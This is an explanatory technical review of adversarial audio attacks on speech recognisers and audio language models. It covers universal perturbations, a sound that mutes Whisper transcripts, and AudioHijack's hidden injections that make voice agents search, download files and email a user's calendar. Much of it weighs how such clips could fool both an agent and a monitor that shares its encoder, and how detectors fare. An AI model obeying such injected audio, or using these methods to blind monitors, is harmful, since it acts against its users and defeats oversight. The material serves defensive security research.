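The researchers tested this on Qwen2-Audio with three phrases. For each phrase, they computed one perturbation on audiobook recordings and added it unchanged to 1,000 new clips from each of three collections. The table shows how often Qwen2-Audio transcribed the attacker's phrase.

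| Recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accented, phone-quality speech | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| Audiobooks | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| One-second spoken words | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise with the same loudness limit never produced any of the phrases. The perturbation is universal: the attacker computes it once and can add it to almost any recording. This makes it much more practical than Carlini and Wagner's method, which computes a new perturbation for every clip. Leaving out the language model also halved the memory needed and made each step of the search 3.7 times faster.

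A success means that the model wrote down the phrase exactly, apart from punctuation and some alternative spellings of "Qwen". The model controlled no lock and had no tools, so the experiment shows that it misheard the audio, not that it would obey the command. The evidence that people would miss the perturbation is also weak, because it includes only the loudness limit and a comparison of spectrograms (pictures of the sound's frequencies over time), with no listening test.

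The study argues that the same perturbation threatens every product with the same encoder, but it tested only one audio language model and one encoder. The argument is strong for a monitor that runs an unmodified copy of the agent's encoder. The calculation doesn't depend on Qwen's language model, so Whisper's decoder would receive numbers close to those for "unlock the door" and would probably transcribe the clip that way. Playing the clips to Whisper-large-v3 would settle the question, but no one seems to have published such a test.

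The researchers suggest defending the encoder, for example by randomising how it computes acoustic features or by checking its output for anomalies. They didn't test these defences. Anomalies might be difficult to detect because the attack makes the encoder's output look like ordinary speech.

### Encoders trained separately on similar recordings

Two encoders with different weights can share a misrecognition if their training was similar enough. *Watch What You Pretrain For*, by Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, found this in recognisers that learn in two stages. First, in self-supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict hidden parts of the sound in thousands of hours of speech without transcripts. Then, in fine-tuning, it learns to turn speech into text, using a smaller set of transcribed recordings. Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, Data2Vec, UniSpeech-SAT and WavLM all work this way and have nearly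 identical networks, though their developers pretrained them separately, with different prediction tasks.

The researchers took 85 short clips of audiobook speech and gave each one a false transcript, a real sentence of similar length from elsewhere in the collection. They computed the perturbation on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together, and used a Data2Vec model to choose the version most likely to work on other models. The perturbation had about a thousandth of the speech's energy. They then ran the perturbed clips through 12 other recognisers.

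| Recogniser | Recordings used for self-supervised pretraining | Words of the false sentence that came through |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, extra large | audiobooks | 80.9% |
| Data2Vec, large | audiobooks | 66% |
| Wav2vec 2.0, three versions | audiobooks | 50.7–55.7% |
| UniSpeech-SAT | audiobooks | 50.4% |
| WavLM | audiobooks and other speech | 21.7% |
| Wav2vec 2.0, large | Common Voice | 19.7% |
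| Four other recognisers | none | 5.9–7.5% |

The last column is 100 percent minus the word error rate measured against the attacker's sentence, so 66 percent means that roughly two in three words matched, not two in three clips. Some of the 6 or 7 percent at the bottom may be coincidence, since any two English sentences are likely to share words such as "the". But these results are very different from those for copies of DeepSpeech, where no complete command transferred. If an agent used HuBERT and its monitor used wav2vec 2.0, most of the attacker's sentence could appear in both transcripts of a clip like these, and a loose comparison might accept them as the same request.

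The 12 recognisers differ in several ways, so the researchers also trained versions of wav2vec 2.0 without pretraining to isolate its effect. For this test they used a simpler attack and counted matching characters instead of words. Two random sentences match on 15 to 20 percent of characters, so only scores above that suggest a real effect. Perturbations carried over between separately pretrained versions with scores of 25 to 47 percent when both had been fully fine-tuned. Scores between a pretrained and an unpretrained version were 11 percent or lower. The two unpretrained versions scored about 20 percent on each other's clips, so sharing a design without pretraining helped the attacker very little.

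The researchers also compared copies of one pretrained network with networks pretrained separately. Three of the versions were copies of the same pretrained network, fine-tuned on 1, 10 and 960 hours of transcribed speech. Perturbations computed on the 10-hour copy scored 64 and 81 percent on the other two copies. On two larger wav2vec 2.0 models that were pretrained separately, they scored 13 and 6 percent, no better than chance. Fine-tuning a public encoder for a monitor therefore does not make the monitor independent of an agent that uses the original encoder. Nafez and colleagues found the same for untargeted errors.

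The researchers attribute the effect to what each kind of training forces a network to learn. Speech is so redundant that a person can follow it with most of the frequencies missing. Two recognisers trained only to transcribe can therefore rely on different clues and reach the same accuracy. Networks trained to predict hidden parts of the sound need to learn nearly everything about it, so two of them rely on more of the same clues. A perturbation that imitates a whole sentence has to fake many clues, and it transfers to another network only if that network uses most of them too.

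They ran two experiments, and the results fit one part of this explanation, that attacks with more demanding targets transfer less. In the first, they attacked an image classifier, trying to control only its top label, then its top two labels in order, and so on. As the number of labels grew, the attack still worked over 95 percent of the time on that classifier, but its success on another one fell from above 30 percent to about 10 percent, the level of chance. In the second, they trained five small speech recognisers without self-supervised pretraining and tried only to add the word "But" to the start of each transcript. This easier attack transferred 18 percent of the time. The central claim, that pretrained networks share more clues, remains a hypothesis, and they say it would be hard to test directly.

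Whisper was trained on transcribed speech instead, and attacks on the wav2vec family don't seem to transfer to it easily. Xie and colleagues tried several changes to make their perturbations work on Whisper-small, such as giving the attack the correct transcript and computing the perturbation on HuBERT instead of wav2vec 2.0. None of them helped, even though the attack only had to cause errors.

### A sound that silences Whisper

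An attacker may not need the monitor to pick up the false command if it picks up nothing. Whisper's decoder finishes every transcript with a special marker that means "end of text". Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, searched for a sound that would make Whisper choose this marker first, so that the transcript ends before it begins. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds and goes in front of the recording. In symbols, they looked for the sound *u* that maximises the product, over many recordings *x*, of

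Pr(first output is the end marker | *u* followed by *x*).

The researchers made a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models and tested it on audiobook clips that hadn't been used to make it. Depending on the model, the sound prevented any transcript for between 97.8 and 99.7 percent of the clips. Random noise of the same length had no effect. On talks, television broadcasts and short read sentences, the figure stayed above 92 percent. The clips that still produced a transcript were mostly long, and their transcripts were missing much of the text. Judging by its spectrum, the sound probably resembles a short burst of static, so a person might notice it but wouldn't recognise it as an attack.

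A sound computed on one size of Whisper didn't silence the other sizes in any of the six combinations the researchers tried, such as playing the tiny model's sound to the medium model. Computing one sound on several models at once helped a little. One sound silenced both the tiny and base models in more than 98 percent of clips, and another silenced both tiny and medium in more than 95 percent, but none silenced three sizes. The researchers didn't test Whisper's large models.

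Raina and colleagues point out that the end marker, unlike a word, has no natural sound. Every size of Whisper has to represent "zoo" in a way that fits how people say it, and its nearest neighbours in the models are pieces of text such as "Z" and "j". The end marker has no such constraint, and its neighbours include "Male" and "Pro" in the tiny model and "Everyone" and "sound" in the medium one. This can't be a complete explanation, because by the researchers' measure 5 of the 12 pairs of models they compared were similar enough for a shared sound to exist.

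Attacks that only garble the transcript seem to transfer more easily between Whisper models of different sizes. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports that clips made to mislead Whisper-small also misled Whisper-tiny and Whisper-large. Listeners judged 86 percent of those clips indistinguishable from the originals. A monitor that uses a different size of Whisper than the agent may therefore be unaffected by the muting sound but still mistranscribe other attack clips.

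The multilingual Whisper models can also translate speech into English. Raina and colleagues played the same sounds to them in this mode, using recordings in four other languages. The table shows how often each sound silenced the model it was made for.

| Whisper model | Transcribing English | Translating French | Translating German | Translating Russian | Translating Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
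| Tiny | 99.6% | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| Base | 99.5% | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Small | 98.7% | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| Medium | 97.8% | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

Both modes used the same encoder and decoder. Only the task setting and the language of the recording changed, but this defeated most of the attacks on the medium model.

A silenced monitor fails differently from one that transcribes the false command. A monitor that only looks for suspicious requests finds none in an empty transcript and approves the clip. If the system compares the monitor's transcript with the agent's action, the attack is obvious, because an empty transcript can't justify sending an email. An operator can also hold any action when the transcript is empty but a separate detector finds speech in the clip. Whisper has its own speech detector, and Raina and colleagues confirmed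 that the muting sound never made it report "no speech".

Sharing a model protects against this particular attack. If a pipeline agent and its monitor both use Whisper-medium, the sound mutes both, and the agent receives no command. The attack is useful only if the agent can still process speech, which might happen when the agent is an audio language model with Whisper's encoder and the monitor is the complete Whisper recogniser, since Whisper's decoder produces the end marker. An attacker could put the muting sound before a plainly spoken command in an uploaded file, and the agent might pick up the command while the monitor transcribes nothing. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

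### Different encoders in SoundBreak

The *SoundBreak* study examines how perturbations carry over between models with different encoders. Hussain and colleagues computed a ten-second sound and repeated it over a video's audio track to make a model answer questions about the video wrongly. On one set of questions, an attack on VideoLLaMA2's encoder turned 89 percent of the model's correct answers into wrong ones. An attack that directly lowered the probability of the correct answer, without targeting the encoder specifically, changed only 10 percent. The encoder seems to be an especially weak point, although the same sounds were much less effective on questions about musical performances.

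The study concludes that the attacks transfer poorly, but it used the weaker attack to test transfer between complete models. The version made for VideoLLaMA2 succeeded 10.3 percent of the time on that model, 4.6 percent on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 3.6 percent on Qwen 3 Omni. The versions made for Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni succeeded only 5.1 and 4.4 percent of the time on their own targets, too rarely to show much about transfer. The Qwen 3 Omni version did almost as well on Qwen 2.5 Omni, at 3.8 percent.

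Hussain and colleagues measured how far the stronger attack shifted each encoder's output, using cosine similarity, where 1 means no change. The sound computed on VideoLLaMA2's encoder reduced the similarity to 0.50 on that encoder, but to no lower than 0.62 on the others. This is reasonable evidence that an encoder attack is weaker on a different encoder. The sounds computed for the two Whisper-style encoders hardly worked even on those encoders, with similarities of 0.74 and 0.93, so the study can't show whether an effective attack on one Whisper-style encoder would also work on another.

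Some of these sounds disrupted Whisper's transcripts, with reported success rates of 97 and 98 percent, but they were very loud. One had about 14 times the energy of the original audio, and the other had 1.5 times. The disruption seemed to depend more on the amount of noise than on its design. A monitor that can't make out the words would cause a mismatch with the agent, but it wouldn't repeat a command.

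In the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Hussain and colleagues tested four models instead of three and added simulated room echoes. The attacks worked despite the echoes, but transfer between models and encoders was still limited.

### What a different language model changes

When the agent and monitor have identical encoders, their outputs can differ only because of the components after the encoder, but those components can still affect whether an attack works on both. In AudioHijack's test, audio made on Voxtral-Mini succeeded on Voxtral-Small between 14 and 65 percent of the time, depending on the behaviour the attacker wanted, even though the two have different language models. The attack used all of Voxtral-Mini, including its language model, so some of the perturbation may have been specific to that language model. U-TLSA does not depend on the language model, so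 it might transfer better, but that remains a prediction.

When the language model changes, an attack's exact details seem least likely to carry over. The 14 percent figure was for making Voxtral-Small give the user a particular malicious link, which it had to reproduce exactly. A comparison that requires email addresses and amounts to match exactly might therefore catch some attacks even when the monitor shares the agent's encoder. It would catch far fewer short commands made of common words, such as "unlock the door".

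Language models can also respond differently to the same command. One might obey "I will delete your data" as an instruction, another might ask what the user means, and Whisper's decoder would only transcribe it. A monitor that shares the agent's encoder can therefore still flag a dangerous request by its content, but it will probably approve an encoder attack if it only compares transcripts.

An operator who wants an independent transcript should choose a monitor whose encoder differs from the agent's in design and training data, not only in brand name.

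## AudioHijack: perturbed audio that makes voice agents use their tools

AudioHijack, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2026, had to make the model act on the attacker's words, whereas most of the experiments on shared encoders counted an attack as successful if the model wrote them down. The altered recordings led voice agents to search the web, download files and email a user's calendar to an outside address. The researchers also played some of these recordings to a second model with the same encoder as the first. This is the closest published test to one of a monitor that shares one part with its agent.

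### An altered recording and an unknown request

In this attack, an outsider alters a recording before a user gives it to an assistant with a request, such as transcribing a meeting or naming a song. The outsider cannot see or change the request and doesn't know whether the user will type or speak it.

Such a recording could reach an agent through an upload or an internet call. A self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw could also fetch it from a web page or message by itself, and the owner may never learn that the agent processed the file.

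Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker controls only the material the user wants help with, and has to hide the attack from the user, who is present. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and controls the whole input. Chen and colleagues found one earlier study of indirect prompt injection through audio, by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in 2023. It demonstrated a few cases on two models, with perturbations that people could hear.

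The outsider does need white-box access, but many developers publish their model's weights or those of a close relative.

### Controlling the reply

Carlini and Wagner's perturbations made a recogniser write a false transcript, whereas AudioHijack targets the model's reply. To trigger a web search, the researchers chose a reply such as "OK, search for funny Trump memes" and looked for a perturbation that would make the model begin its answer that way. A language model generates each piece of text based partly on what it has already written, so after that sentence it is likely to call the search tool. In other tests, the chosen reply was the tool call itself, in JSON, the structured format that the tool software reads.

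If *r* is the chosen reply, *x* the altered recording and *q* the user's request, the attacker wants a high value of

Pr(*r* | *x*, *q*) = Π<sub>*i*</sub> Pr(*r<sub>i</sub>* | *x*, *q*, *r*<sub>1</sub> … *r*<sub>*i*−1</sub>),

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*th piece of the reply. Because the probabilities multiply, long replies are harder to force than short ones. If a reply has 30 pieces and the model produces each correct one with probability 0.99, it completes the whole reply about 74 percent of the time. With 0.999 per piece, the figure is 97 percent. This may be why tool use suffered more than the other misbehaviours when the researchers made the model's choice of words more random.

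The perturbed sound doesn't have to resemble the command. A second recogniser might transcribe the podcast correctly, and then the only sign of the attack would be that neither the podcast nor the user's request justified the agent's action. Nobody seems to have tested AudioHijack's recordings on an ordinary recogniser, so how often this would happen is unknown.

Chen and colleagues rejected two simpler approaches. The first was to mix a spoken instruction into the recording, which would be easy to hear and would work only on models that follow spoken instructions. The second was to push the encoder's output towards the numbers that stand for the written command, but models represent sound and text too differently for this to work reliably. The encoder-only attack on Qwen2-Audio avoids that problem by imitating encoded speech instead of text.

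### How the search works

Four of the 13 models in the study turn the encoder's output into audio tokens by picking the nearest codebook entry. This makes it harder to search for a perturbation, because a slight change to the sound usually leaves that entry the same and so doesn't show the attacker which direction to try.

AudioHijack gets around this with an approximation. The model still uses the nearest entry when it computes its reply. But when the attacker calculates how to change the sound, the calculation treats the choice as a blend of all the entries, with weights

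*w<sub>k</sub>* = exp((−*d<sub>k</sub>* + *g<sub>k</sub>*)/*τ*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp((−*d<sub>j</sub>* + *g<sub>j</sub>*)/*τ*).

Here *d<sub>k</sub>* is the distance to entry *k*, *g<sub>k</sub>* is a random number that makes the search try different entries, and *τ* sets how smooth the blend is. For a codebook with two entries at distances 1 and 2, without the random numbers and with *τ* set to 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If a small change to the sound makes the distances 1.4 and 1.6, the model still picks the first entry, but the weights become 0.55 and 0.45. This shows the attacker that the change moves the sound towards the second entry.

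The attacker also doesn't know what the user will request. A perturbation fitted to one request often fails on others, so the researchers averaged the loss over many requests, typed and spoken. In failed attacks, they found that most of the model's attention went to the user's request. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier part of the input influences the next piece of text. They added a penalty that applies whenever the audio's share of the attention falls below a set level.

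A comparison on Voxtral-Mini shows the separate effects of training over many requests and adding the attention penalty. Perturbations computed for a single pair of requests, one typed and one spoken, succeeded on new requests 18 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the misbehaviour. Perturbations computed over many requests always succeeded more than 77 percent of the time. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points to single-pair attacks but only 1 to 14 to many-request attacks, so most of the improvement came from training over many requests. Even 20 requests were enough to keep the success rate above 64 percent, so an attacker evidently doesn't need to predict what the user will ask.

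The remaining part of the method disguises the change as room echo. Carlini and Wagner added a perturbation to the recording, which a listener may hear as hiss, especially in pauses. AudioHijack passes the recording through a short filter *h*:

*x̂*(*t*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *h*(*j*) *x*(*t* − *j*)

With the filter (1, 0, 0.3), for example, each new sample is the original sample plus 0.3 times the one two steps earlier, which adds a faint echo. Real rooms add thousands of overlapping reflections in the same way. The researchers started from the measured echo of a real room and gave each short stretch of the recording its own filter. The search then adjusted these filters, with a penalty for moving far from the natural echo. The output is silent wherever the recording is, apart from the tail of the last sound, so the pauses have no hiss.

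### Results on 13 models

The models had between two and nine billion parameters and came from several companies and research groups. Chen and colleagues tried to make them misbehave in six ways: claiming to hear nothing, refusing an ordinary request, stating a falsehood, sending the user a malicious link, taking on a different persona, and misusing tools.

For the five that involve no tools, they chose ten replies and tested each on every model. For each pair of reply and model, they altered one 15-second recording, using 100 requests to compute the perturbation and another 100 to test it. This gives 13,000 trials but only 130 altered recordings, so the experiment tests the attack more thoroughly across different requests than across different recordings.

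Three other language models judged whether each response showed the intended behaviour. Averaged over the 13 models, the attack's success rate ranged from 84 to 94 percent depending on the misbehaviour. Results varied more with spoken requests than with typed ones, and success fell slightly with very long requests. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni resisted falsehoods slightly better than the rest because they were more likely to correct the false statement in later responses.

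SpeechGPT was the exception, with the attack succeeding only 15 to 42 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its codebook, which has only 1,000 audio tokens, while GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio have more than 16,300. A smaller codebook gives the attacker fewer ways to adjust what the language model receives. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model that differs from the others in more than its codebook. If it is correct, a monitor with a small codebook might be harder to hijack, though it would also lose some detail of the sound.

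The attack works less often in long recordings. The researchers altered 15 seconds within longer recordings of company earnings calls to try to make Gemma-3n, the smallest model, respond that it couldn't hear anything. This worked 97 percent of the time in a one-minute recording and 58 percent in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the success rate to 89 percent. An hour-long meeting might need an even longer altered passage, but the group's hardware couldn't process recordings longer than ten minutes.

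### Making an agent use its tools

Three of the models can use tools: Ultravox-v5, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini. The researchers gave them tools to search the web, download a file, list calendar events and send email. An attempt counted as a success only if the model called the right tool, in valid syntax, with the details the attacker wanted.

| Unauthorised action | Form of the chosen reply | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
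|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | JSON | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Search the web | sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Download a file | JSON | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Download a file | sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| List the calendar, then email it | sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% |

In these tests, the web search in JSON averaged 96 percent success across the three models and emailing the calendar averaged 79 percent, which are the two ends of the study's headline range. The attacker can't write the email command in JSON beforehand, because the email has to contain calendar entries that the agent hasn't yet looked up. The attack worked even though the model had to look up the calendar and then send the email on its own.

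Voxtral-Mini resisted this last attack more than the others. It wrote the attacker's sentence in 89 percent of trials but completed both steps in only 59 percent, often because it asked the user for confirmation before sending the email. A user who saw the unfamiliar address could then have stopped the email. But the model didn't ask consistently, so an operator can't rely on it to do so. It would be safer to have ordinary software hold every outgoing email until the user approves it, since a perturbation can't make that software skip the approval step.

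Even if the recording sounds normal, a user might also notice the attack from the assistant's reply, such as a sudden announcement that it will send the calendar to someone. This helps little if the application hides tool calls from the user or the agent is working through a folder of files overnight.

### Stealth without listeners

The study calls its perturbations imperceptible but did not test them on human listeners. Its evidence is signal measurements on five of the models, covering only the misbehaviours that don't involve tools. On average, the difference between the altered clips and the reference had about 1/1,000 to 1/700 of the clip's energy. Music hid the changes best by this measure, probably because it often contains echo already.

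The reference was the original recording with natural echo added, so the measurements leave out the echo, which a listener could hear by comparing the altered clip with the original. Most victims would never have the original to compare, and might think the speaker was in a large room. For speech, the altered clips scored 3.16 on PESQ, a standard estimate of how listeners would rate sound quality, which runs up to about 4.5. The best version of the older method, with added noise, scored 2.23. The echo is a clear improvement, but a score of 3.16 suggests that some of the remaining distortion could be audible. Chen and colleagues published samples for people to judge for themselves.

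### Microsoft's and Mistral's services

To test whether the attack would work on commercial products, the researchers selected, for each misbehaviour, 50 trials that had succeeded on their own copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. They sent the audio to the companies' online versions of these models without knowing how the services present tools to the model. They also sent recordings made on Voxtral-Mini to the larger Voxtral-Small, which has the same encoder but a different language model.

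| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Sends a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two columns show how much less often the attack works on a service than on a local copy of the model the service is based on. Every selected trial had already worked locally, but only 65 percent of the tool attacks worked on Mistral's version of Voxtral-Mini. Differently worded instructions on the service could explain the drop, as could chance, since these models don't give the same reply every time.

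The Voxtral-Small column bears on the crucial term in the earlier formula, the chance that the monitor misses an attack given that the agent was fooled. All of these recordings had fooled the local Voxtral-Mini. If that model were the agent and Voxtral-Small ran beside it on the same audio and request, the column would show how often the attack hijacked both, which is 41 percent of the time for tool misuse. Averaged over the six misbehaviours, the success rate falls from 72 percent on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini to 45 percent on Voxtral-Small, so replacing the language model removed a little over a third of the remaining attacks.

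A language model eight times the size therefore gave some protection, but far less than a separately trained recogniser gave against Carlini and Wagner's method, where complete commands almost never transferred. The larger model protected most against malicious links, which have to be exact, and least against refusals, which can be worded in many ways.

These percentages are rough, since with 50 trials chance alone could move the 41 percent by about 14 points in either direction. They also don't show how much of the transfer is due to the encoder, because the two Voxtral models come from one company and probably share training data and methods. There is no comparison with a model of similar size that has an unrelated encoder. Chen and colleagues say only that the attack does not yet generalise well between models, especially those from different families.

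Voxtral-Small was also acting as the agent in these tests. A monitor would receive a different prompt, perhaps asking whether the recording contains an instruction that the user did not give. The different prompt may not protect it much, because AudioHijack is designed to work whatever request comes with the audio, and the monitor's question is another such request. The attack that makes a model report that it hears nothing would be particularly useful against a monitor.

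But the attacker has to fool both the agent and the monitor with the same clip. If the clip makes both write "OK, download from this address", the monitor has obviously been hijacked, because that sentence doesn't answer the question it was given. An operator who lets an action proceed only after a plain "no instruction found" would block this attack. The attacker would then need a perturbation that produces a tool call under the agent's prompt and an all-clear under the monitor's, and nobody seems to have published an attempt. The 41 percent figure may therefore overstate the danger to a well-designed monitor. The other 59 percent is not a detection rate, since a model that escapes hijacking may answer the request without detecting anything odd.

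### What the companies said

Chen and colleagues reported the vulnerability to Microsoft and Mistral and sent them examples. According to Futurism, Mistral did not reply when *IEEE Spectrum* asked for comment. Microsoft thanked the researchers and said that the study tested resilience through "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", whereas in practice developers often build models into applications. It said it offers developers tools and guidance for adding further protection.

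Microsoft has a point about the test, because the researchers used a simple agent, and a finished product might require approval for downloads or block unknown addresses. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't test integrated platforms and devices. But in the statement as Futurism quotes it, Microsoft doesn't name a protection that works against altered audio or say that it has changed its model. It leaves the problem to developers, many of whom will never have heard of the attack. The researchers adapted defences against text-based attacks, and these mostly failed, so adding a layer of protection is not enough unless somebody has tested it against this kind of audio.

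### Background playback in the press

Some news coverage described a different attack. Futurism describes a scenario in which a YouTube video or podcast playing in the background hijacks the reader's smart speaker or phone. An article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, *Así funciona AudioHijack, capaz de tomar el control de tu IA*, describes a microphone picking up the sound and passing it to Gemini, ChatGPT or Siri. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor also mentions smart speakers.

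The study doesn't support these accounts. Its recordings went to the models as digital audio, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between, and the commercial tests covered only the three Microsoft and Mistral services. In the study's threat model, the user gives the recording to the assistant. La Nación also mistakenly says that the attack uses frequencies people can't perceive, as DolphinAttack does. The perturbation reshapes sound that people can hear. The claim that preparing an attack takes about half an hour is better supported. Preparation took 32 minutes for the one-minute recording on Gemma-3n and 107 minutes for the ten-minute one.

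Playback through a loudspeaker is a serious obstacle. The room adds echo and noise, the equipment strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, and the recording can begin at any moment. AudioHijack depends on finely adjusted echo, which a real room's echo might well spoil. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

### Perturbed noise through the air

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) describes a different attack, which used a few seconds of computed noise and worked through the air against Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model. The team, from Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland, presented the work in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The numbers here are from the July 2025 preprint.

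Sadasivan and colleagues had full access to the model and computed noises that would make it output "Hey Qwen", "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" or "Hey Qwen, send money to X". When they fed the noises to the model directly, it output the exact phrase in all ten runs of each of the 12 combinations of phrase, length and loudness. The model was not connected to a calendar or bank account. They call this a basic test that leaves out real wake-word detectors and the password checks that might protect a payment.

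They then played the noise through a laptop's speaker, recorded it on a phone, and gave the model the recording. Noise computed in the ordinary way never worked, so they computed it to survive random changes like those playback might cause: shifts in time, added noise, and missing frequency bands.

| Changes the noise was computed to survive | Success after playback |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Shifts in time | 0% |
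| Shifts in time and added noise | 0% |
| Shifts in time and missing frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Missing frequency bands made the difference, presumably because speakers and microphones distort some frequencies much more than others. The table is convincing evidence that playback is possible, but it gives little idea of how reliable the attack would be in a home. Each percentage comes from ten runs of the model, and the preprint doesn't state the distance between laptop and phone. The phone only recorded the audio and ran no assistant. The noise was also at the louder of the two limits the researchers tried, and they didn't test whether people nearby would find it suspicious.

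When its system prompt told it to ignore background noise, the model still wrote "Hey Qwen" after every playback.

Sadasivan and colleagues also computed noise that only interferes with the user's speech, by pushing the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal values. On 2,000 audiobook clips, the louder version changed 55 percent of the words in the model's transcript, compared with 21 percent for random noise of similar loudness. When they repeated the test through the air with 25 clips, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about its own transcript, averaged about 14, compared with 3 for random noise and 1 for clean speech, though it varied a great deal between clips. The same noise might disrupt a monitor built on Whisper-large-v3, which has the same encoder as the model.

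The noise was easier to disrupt once it had been played through the air. Changing the recording's sampling rate by 20 percent in either direction stopped the attack completely, as did compressing and restoring the recording with EnCodec, a neural audio compressor, at every quality setting. Noise reduction stopped the attack only at full strength. At three-quarters strength, the attack still succeeded every time.

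A monitor that processed a compressed copy of the audio would therefore have disagreed with the agent in these tests, even if it ran the same model. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects compression can design the noise to survive it, as they did with shifts in time.

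## The detectors tested against AudioHijack

Resampling or compression can disable a perturbation that has passed through a loudspeaker. AudioHijack's recordings reach the model as intact digital files, and Chen and colleagues found them harder to stop. No defence had been built for this attack, so the researchers adapted several from text models and speech recognisers. The simplest is a warning to the agent about hidden instructions, and the most successful inspects the agent's internal calculations. All of them rely on the model under attack rather than using a different model to check the recording.

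### Warning the agent

The warning was a longer prompt that explained that audio can carry hidden instructions and gave two short examples. In one, a user asks what language a speaker is using and the assistant answers Spanish. In the other, a user asks for a transcript and the assistant says it will delete all emails. The prompt then told the model to ignore any injected instructions.

On Voxtral-Mini, the warning lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for every misbehaviour except refusals and malicious links. The researchers hadn't adjusted the recordings to allow for the warning. The warning only adds text alongside the recording, which contains no spoken instruction for the model to recognise and ignore.

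### Asking the model to review its answer

The next check runs after the model has answered. The researchers showed Voxtral-Mini the user's instruction and its own answer and asked whether the answer followed injected instructions instead of the user's intent. This caught 28 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 4 percent of ordinary answers.

The review prompt contains only those two pieces of text, without the recording. If a user asks for a transcript and the model answers that the audio is empty, the two texts are consistent, because the recording might have been silent. A refusal looks equally normal, because assistants often refuse requests. The review therefore missed nearly all attacks of these two kinds. It did better with openly malicious answers because the text alone shows the mismatch, as when a user asks for the name of a song and the assistant downloads a file.

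For an agent with tools, the 28 percent average may understate the value of this check, because it includes attacks that make the agent falsely claim the audio is silent, which is less harmful than sending a user's calendar to a stranger. Leaving out the recording also prevents the perturbation from hijacking the review directly. The low detection rate probably reflects the lack of audio evidence and the limited judgement of a three-billion-parameter model.

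### Masking part of the audio

The other checks look for signs that the recording itself is abnormal. Chen and colleagues adapted UniGuardian, a defence for text models, by hiding parts of the encoded audio and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. They expected a perturbation to be brittle, so removing part of it would change the model's reply in a recognisable way.

If *p* is the set of probabilities before masking and *q* the set afterwards, the measure is

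*D* = KL(*p* ‖ *q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*), where KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* log(*p<sub>i</sub>*/*q<sub>i</sub>*).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. *D* is about 0.54 if masking changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, but only about 0.004 if it changes them to 0.88 and 0.12.

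This detector had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85, depending on how much of the audio the researchers masked. AUC is the chance that a random attack gets a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary recording, so guessing would give 0.5. For example, suppose four attacks score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and four ordinary recordings score 5, 4, 2 and 1. The attack scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairings of an attack with an ordinary recording, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875.

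An operator also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. With a threshold of 4.5, the detector in the example misses one attack in four and wrongly flags one ordinary recording in four. When these two shares are equal, their value is called the equal error rate, here 25 percent. So a detector with a respectable AUC can still make many mistakes. The masking detector's equal error rate was between 21 and 36 percent, which Chen and colleagues consider too high where security is critical.

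Masking less of the audio worked better. The researchers suggest that the model is so confident in the attacker's reply that hiding part of the recording has little effect. Heavy masking may also change the answers to ordinary recordings, which would make those recordings harder to tell apart from attacked ones.

### WaveGuard on speech recognisers

Distorting the whole recording is an older way to test for brittleness. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) transcribed each clip with the same recogniser before and after distorting it, and flagged the clip if the two transcripts differed too much. It measured the difference by character error rate, which is the number of letters to change, add or remove to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer transcript.

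In one example, a perturbed clip made DeepSpeech write "browse to evil dot com". After filtering, the transcript became "srown to withe cot gom", a change of ten edits over 22 characters, or an error rate of 0.45. The test works even though the filter didn't recover the speaker's actual words, "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about". The unperturbed clip gave the same transcript with and without filtering.

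WaveGuard used five distortions. Three were simple: lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, rounding the samples to fewer levels, and turning down the highest and lowest frequencies. The fourth, mel inversion, reduced the recording to its energy in 80 frequency bands and rebuilt the sound from those. The fifth, linear predictive coding, described the speech with a simple model of the vocal tract and rebuilt it from that model.

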